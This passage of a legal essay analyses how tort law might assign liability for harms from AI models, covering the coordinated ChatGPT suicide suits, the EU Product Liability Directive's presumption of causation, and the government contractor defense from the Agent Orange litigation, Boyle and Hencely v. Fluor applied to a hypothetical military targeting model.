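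As Lior acknowledges, courts have been reluctant to extend the rule beyond DES, partly because they want the products to be interchangeable. AI models differ in their training and safeguards, even when they come from the same company. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, a page by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, the coordinated California suits against OpenAI arose from one model, GPT-4o. Dividing the damages by market share would charge competitors for a defect that their models may not have. Weinstein's alternative, dividing damages by each company's share of the harm, would require testing how often each AI model misbehaves in the way that hurt people.

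Crimes that involve AI are a harder case because the victim never deals with the company. Ramakrishnan considers a cyberattack by someone using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The developer has no logs of the model's use, which it could keep if it ran the model on its own servers, so victims will struggle to prove that the attacker used it. Under the usual causation rule, developers are therefore less likely to be held liable if they choose the riskier kind of release.

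Dividing liability by market share would not help much, since open-weight models are often downloaded for free and users modify their copies. Weinstein's burden-shifting rule might work better. Victims would have to prove that some AI model had made the attack possible, and each developer that had carelessly ignored the danger would then have to show that its own model was not responsible. Developers with logs could often do this, so the rule would give them a reason to keep logs. It would be harsh on developers of open-weight models, who often lack such logs and might have to pay for attacks in which their models played no part.

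### The chatbot injury suits

Families and users are suing OpenAI over suicides, self-harm and killings in which they say ChatGPT played a part. Murphy's *Order Re* (2026), a California judge's coordination order from February, listed at least nine such suits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December. Coordination puts similar suits before one judge but, unlike a class action, leaves each family with its own claim. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman has appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs.

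The families and OpenAI are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and leave the families with claims such as negligence. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but its ruling does not bind California judges.

In April a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October.

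Unlike the veterans, these plaintiffs have a record of the exposure. ChatGPT's logs contain every message, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes what the chatbot wrote to one user, Zane Shamblin, on the morning he died. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April, says that "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Judges can also order the company to hand over another person's logs, as one did for a woman whose ex-boyfriend had allegedly stalked her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

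A transcript proves exposure but not, by itself, causation. Suicide, like lymphoma, also happens to people who were never exposed, and OpenAI has argued in one of the cases, *Raine*, that the user was already mentally ill. Still, unlike with a chemical, jurors can read a conversation and judge what it did to someone, much as they would if another person had written the messages.

The families must also show that OpenAI's carelessness caused the death, not just that its chatbot did. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), thinks this requirement will often defeat plaintiffs. If the complaint is that a company did too little testing, plaintiffs have to prove that more testing would have prevented the harmful reply, and nobody can determine that from the model's inner workings.

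Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. When a company fails to give a warning, for instance, many courts presume that the user would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The same court, the Second Circuit, had ruled against the veterans, but this reasoning would not have helped them because they could not show that the herbicide had raised their risk. It may help a family with a transcript and good evidence that the company was careless.

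### Losses that may not be legal injuries

AI may also eliminate jobs or fill the internet with unreliable material. Lawsuits over these losses would face a bigger obstacle than causation, because negligence law rarely compensates for purely financial loss. A worker who loses a job to a cheaper competitor generally has no claim against the competitor. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize more economic and emotional injuries, but only when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, for example by stealing. That would not usually cover workers replaced by software, since replacing them is normally lawful.

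Unreliable information harms nearly everyone a little, so it is hard to say who has lost what. The closest parallel in Wilf-Townsend's article is an "aggregate wrong". He imagines a company that unlawfully trains a language model on the books of many minor authors. Removing any one book would not make the model worse, but removing all of them would leave it not good enough to sell, so no single author can claim a share of the profits. If Agent Orange caused cancer, by contrast, it did so in particular veterans, even if nobody could identify them. Wilf-Townsend thinks aggregate wrongs may need new legislation. For lost jobs, a public benefit like the one in the Agent Orange Act seems more realistic than a lawsuit.

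### Are lawsuits the right tool?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best available liability rule, but that lawsuits alone are inadequate for governing the most advanced AI and in some respects make things worse. Society depends on the developers of these models to discover their dangers, but a developer that investigates them creates evidence for future plaintiffs, including evidence that it knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages.

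The threat of damages also deters a company less once the harm exceeds what the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule does somewhat better because a careful company might escape liability. He concludes that government or neutral experts need to check models in advance. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, which suggests that lawsuits are unlikely to replace those checks.

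In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic about tort law. They argue that a court can decide whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its output. They would apply different rules to different uses of AI instead of one rule to all of them. Ramakrishnan agrees that the opacity of models need not prevent such decisions, and notes that courts judge human mistakes without understanding the brain.

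This is a good answer to the claim that judges cannot cope with AI. It does not address disasters too large to compensate, or suits that come too late. The first Agent Orange suit was filed in 1978, eight years after the government stopped using the herbicide in Vietnam.

### Europe's presumption of causation

The European Union has changed the rules of proof by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, so it settles for Europe whether product liability applies to AI, which OpenAI and the families are disputing in California. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must pass the necessary laws by that date. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the deadline as 6 December, apparently by mistake.

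Claimants normally still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. But a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the point is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to rebut the presumption. American courts are stricter in toxic exposure cases. Faegre Drinker notes that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit recently reaffirmed, in two suits against BP, that plaintiffs must prove both general and specific causation.

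The presumption helps people whose evidence is hard to obtain or understand. It probably would not help the brokerage's customers, because a 20% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, although national courts will have to decide what the word means. The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of personal data files, so financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough. A European family whose child died after talking to a chatbot could therefore invoke the presumption, but the brokerage's customers and the video creators could not.

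## Would the government contractor defense protect a company that supplies AI to the military?

The defense would probably protect the company against lawsuits over features that the military chose, such as the confidence threshold a targeting model must meet before it marks a person as a combatant, but probably not against lawsuits over choices that the military left to the company, such as what data to train the model on. The hardest case is a flaw that the military knew about and accepted. The makers of Agent Orange won on roughly that basis in 2008, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) has weakened the argument.

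The defense depends on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Injured people usually sue under state law, so without the defense a state jury could make a company pay damages for building exactly what the military ordered.

### The defense in the Agent Orange case

In 1982 Pratt ruled that a herbicide maker would escape liability if it proved three things:

1. the government established the specifications for Agent Orange;
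2. the company's product met them in all material respects; and
3. the government knew at least as much as the company about the dangers to people.

The veterans wanted a much narrower defense, which a company would lose if it helped write the specifications or chose a manufacturing process that affected the amount of dioxin. Pratt disagreed because he thought courts should not make weapons suppliers question the military's needs in wartime. He required a company to share what it knew, but not to run tests that the contract did not call for. Pratt also mentioned a limit that matters for AI. The defense would be "far more restricted" if the contract contained only a performance specification, which sets a result and leaves the supplier to decide how to achieve it.

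Under Pratt's version of the defense, a company that had never looked for dangers had nothing to disclose. Weinstein's 1984 rule fixed this by comparing what the government knew with what the company knew or should have known. However, it also excused a company if the government would have gone ahead anyway.

In 1987 the Second Circuit thought the companies won under either version, so it did not choose between them. Winter found that the government had known at least as much as the companies about dioxin's links to chloracne and liver damage, and had kept ordering the herbicide. He added that a supplier has to disclose a danger only if there is substantial scientific evidence for it and it is serious enough to weigh against the military benefits. He thought that judges and juries are not competent to make that comparison, and that the military sometimes needs technology that nobody has fully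 tested. He also thought it unfair to make the supplier the only possible source of damages when the *Feres* doctrine protects the government.

This part of the ruling had a weak foundation because the veterans' lawyers barely argued the point. They asserted in one sentence of their brief that the facts were in dispute and referred the judges to 569 pages of documents without explaining them.

### The helicopter hatch

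The US Supreme Court created a national rule the next year in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, which had built the helicopter, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward because water pressure held an outward-opening hatch shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

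By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the product matched those specifications; and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of.

Justice Scalia based this protection, which no statute gives suppliers, on the exception for policy decisions in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Choosing a design for military equipment is such a decision, since it often means accepting less safety for more combat effectiveness. Scalia thought it made little sense to protect that choice when the government builds the equipment itself but not when it hires a company. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the design feature. The third removes an incentive for the company to hide risks in order to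 keep its contract.

Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule. A supplier that played a real part in the design would have had to warn of the risks, tell the government about safer alternatives it knew of, and get clear permission to proceed. Scalia rejected this because it would discourage companies from contributing their expertise. An AI company therefore has to show that the military approved the relevant feature, but not that the military designed the model.

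Scalia also gave two examples of suits that could generally go ahead. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the maker to include a safety feature, because the maker can obey both the contract and state law. And if an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open.

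Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that the required approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or could not have recognized it. He pointed out that the rule would apply to anyone a design injured, including children on a beach where the helicopter might have crashed. He thought only Congress could create such a defense. Lower courts have partly met his first objection by requiring officials to review a design meaningfully. Meaningful review may be difficult with AI, because an official can read a full technical description of a model and still not know when it will fail.

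### The 2008 decisions

The Second Circuit (2008) applied *Boyle* to the veterans who became ill too late to claim from the settlement fund. They argued first that Agent Orange was a stock product, since companies had sold similar mixtures as early as 1948. Judge Robert Sack answered that commercial 2,4,5-T had a concentration of at most 55%, while the military required more than 90%. Officials had also insisted on a purity of 98% and a new chemical test at a 1968 meeting, over the industry's objections.

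The veterans' better argument was about how the companies made the herbicide. They said that Boehringer, a German manufacturer, used a slower, lower-temperature process that left no dioxin detectable at the time. The companies conceded that their contracts did not specify a process or a level of toxicity. Dow had even adopted Boehringer's method, or a similar one, while the government was asking for increasing amounts of Agent Orange. Sack accepted that a jury might find that the companies could have met their contracts with a safer product, which would make the case resemble the air conditioner example.

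The companies still won, because the army had considered the danger itself. At Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland in April 1963, officials reviewed the evidence on Agent Purple, a related mixture that the veterans considered the most toxic of all. They concluded that it posed no health hazard as the military was using it, and the government went on ordering the herbicides. Sack relied on *Lewis v. Babcock*, in which the Air Force had reordered a parachute cable after learning that its protective coating was easily cut. He held that reordering a product with knowledge of its defects has the same effect as writing them into the specifications.

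This stretched the precedent, because the Air Force knew its cable had a flaw, whereas the officials at Edgewood had decided the herbicide was safe.

On the third condition, Sack doubted the companies had conclusively shown that they told the government everything they knew. But he thought two parties could never know exactly the same things throughout a long relationship, and that the companies had to disclose only dangers that might have changed the military's decision. The only danger the companies knew of for people handling the herbicide was chloracne, and the officials at Edgewood had heard about skin reactions.

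On the same day, the same judges rejected a suit by Vietnamese people who blamed Agent Orange for illnesses and birth defects. The contractor defense defeated their ordinary injury claims. The judges rejected their claims under international law because they found that no established rule at the time of the spraying prohibited using a herbicide that was not meant to hurt people.

### *Hencely v. Fluor*

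*Boyle* was about equipment, but several federal appeals courts extended its reasoning to contractors that provide services in war zones (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of that extension in April 2026, by six votes to three.

Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 he blew himself up there, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The army had required Fluor to hire Afghans and had cleared Nayeb to work on the base, even though it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. The army still found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. Fluor had let Nayeb check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and had failed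 to escort him off the base after his shift.

The lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit, holding that federal law preempts claims arising from combat activities under military command even when the contractor disobeyed the military. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do exactly what the plaintiff complains about. The army had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner and repeated that suppliers generally have no protection for stock products or for defects that the specifications do not address. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was liable.

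Justice Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so state law has no place in a dispute over security on a base in a war zone. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the army for clearing Nayeb. Commanders might then have to testify, and a jury might have to judge a policy that accepted some danger to win Afghan support. Thomas replied that the appeals court had itself found that Hencely's claims did not require evaluating military judgments. He also noted that Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it did for those that carry out nuclear weapons tests.

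### A targeting model that misidentifies civilians

Robinson's *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* points out that militaries increasingly use algorithms to help choose targets. Suppose a company sells the army a model that scans drone video and marks people as likely combatants. The contract requires the model to classify 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians correctly in a test. It passes, but in use it often mistakes farmers carrying tools for armed men, because its training data included few farmers. An officer approves a strike on one such group, and the farmers' families sue the company.

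An accuracy target is much like a cooling capacity. The company could have met it and also trained the model on more pictures of farmers, so state law and the contract do not conflict. The families would have a weaker case if they challenged a decision by the army. For example, the army might have told the company to mark anyone with at least a 60% chance of being a combatant, to miss fewer real combatants. If the families argued that the threshold should have been 90%, their claim would resemble the one about the hatch, because the company could not have obeyed both the army and state law.

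The company would find it easier to show that the model conformed to the contract. If the drones film 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants, the model will correctly mark 95 combatants and wrongly mark 495 civilians. About 84% of the people it marks are then civilians, but it has met its target. Agent Orange conformed in the same sense. The contracts set no limit on dioxin, and the veterans' own expert agreed that herbicide containing it could meet the specifications. A loose target is easier to meet, but it also makes it harder to argue that the army approved this particular flaw. Updates could also weaken the defense, because the army may not have approved a version released after its test.

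It is less clear who knew more about the model's failures. The company knows its training data and laboratory results, while the army knows how the model performs in the field and may keep that secret. *Boyle* requires a supplier to warn only about dangers it actually knew about, so a company that never checked how its model treats farmers has nothing to disclose. This gives the company a reason not to check. Weinstein's version of the defense would have removed that reason by including dangers the supplier "should have known" about. If the company did check and found the problem, a general notice that the model makes mistakes would probably not be enough, because Sack required suppliers to inform the government fully about dangers serious enough to influence its decision.

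The company could reasonably reply that it had adapted the model to the army's needs, for instance by training it on military drone footage. Sack accepted that a product made from commercial components can still be custom. But this argument helps less if the flaw comes from a general-purpose model that the company sells to everyone, since nobody in the government chose that feature.

The company could also say that the army had tested the model, discovered the problem with farmers and renewed the contract anyway. Under the 2008 decision, that would count as approval. Thomas did not mention that decision, and his remarks about products were not essential to a case about services, but they fit badly with the idea that the government can approve a defect its specifications do not address. The company would probably win if the army had put in writing that the errors were tolerable because the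 model saved soldiers' lives, since the renewal would then look like a military decision. It would probably lose if a purchasing officer had renewed the contract after seeing a few complaints. The herbicide makers' position, in which officials had looked at the danger and wrongly dismissed it, now seems much less secure than it did in 2008.

The company would also point to the officer who approved the strike. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* explains that operators are generally supposed to verify the targets that AI generates, but may defer to it too readily. Thomas left open whether federal law preempts suits that challenge the military's own battlefield decisions. The families would therefore try to keep the trial focused on the model's design, while the company would try to shift it to the decision to strike. Alito's objections are more persuasive here than in *Hencely*,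 because it is hard to judge a targeting model without asking how much risk to civilians the military was willing to accept. The government could also invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold test results and video, which might leave the families without proof.

If the company runs and updates the model itself, a court might treat the model as a service, like Fluor's work at Bagram, instead of as equipment. *Boyle*'s three conditions might not apply directly in that case, but the company would still have to show that the government ordered or authorized what it did.

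The government may sometimes give a supplier very clear orders. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic sued the Trump administration after the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its AI for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's suit is not an injury claim, but if the government made a supplier remove a safeguard, the supplier would have a strong defense against anyone who sued because it was missing.

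### Who could sue, and who would pay?

Soldiers whom a company's AI model mistook for the enemy could sue the company, but the *Feres* doctrine would bar them from suing the government. Foreign civilians would also have little hope of suing the government, since the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat activities in wartime, as Law Journal Newsletters' *Application of the Government Contractor Defense Affirmed in Agent Orange Cases* (2008) notes. They could sue the company, but it could raise the contractor defense against civilians as well as soldiers. In 1987 the Second Circuit relied on that defense, along with time limits, in dismissing civilians' suits over Agent Orange.

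A foreign family might also have to sue under the law of the country where the strike took place. Alito raised this problem in *Hencely*, where Afghan law might have governed, and noted that the Afghan civil code covers causation in a single sentence.

If the defense succeeds, the injured people bear the loss, unless the government chooses to compensate them. If it fails, the company may have to pay for the military's mistakes as well as its own. Alito pointed out that under South Carolina law, Fluor could owe Hencely all of his compensatory damages even if the army was partly at fault, because he cannot sue the army.

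Scalia assumed in *Boyle* that suppliers would pass liability costs on to the government by raising their prices, but they can do so only if they foresee the liability. Two of the herbicide makers, Hercules and Thompson, paid more than $20 million between them in the settlement and later tried to recover it. According to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996), Hercules had wanted all the business, but the Defense Department wanted to hire Thompson too. The government had also used its powers under the Defense Production Act to direct production of the herbicide.

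The companies lost in the appeals court in *Hercules Incorporated v. the United States*. The majority reasoned that they had settled voluntarily, because the contractor defense would have protected them. A dissenting judge thought the government should not escape the consequences of using a product it knew might be dangerous.

The majority's reasoning was harsh on the companies, because nobody could be sure in 1984 that the defense would succeed. Pratt had accepted it for Hercules, but Weinstein brought the company back into the case after he took over. In the companies' appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court, a justice asked what would have happened if Pratt had stayed on the case. The companies' lawyer argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover their losses, or had guaranteed that its specifications were safe to follow. The Justice Department replied that the Defense Production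 Act created no such promise.

The companies lost again in 1996. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that when the government supplies specifications, it guarantees that a contractor can make a satisfactory product from them, but this guarantee doesn't cover later lawsuits over the product. He also found it unlikely that officials had implicitly agreed to cover unlimited losses, because federal law generally forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. Congress lets some agencies promise in advance to cover unusually hazardous risks, so an AI company that wants this protection has to get it written into the contract.
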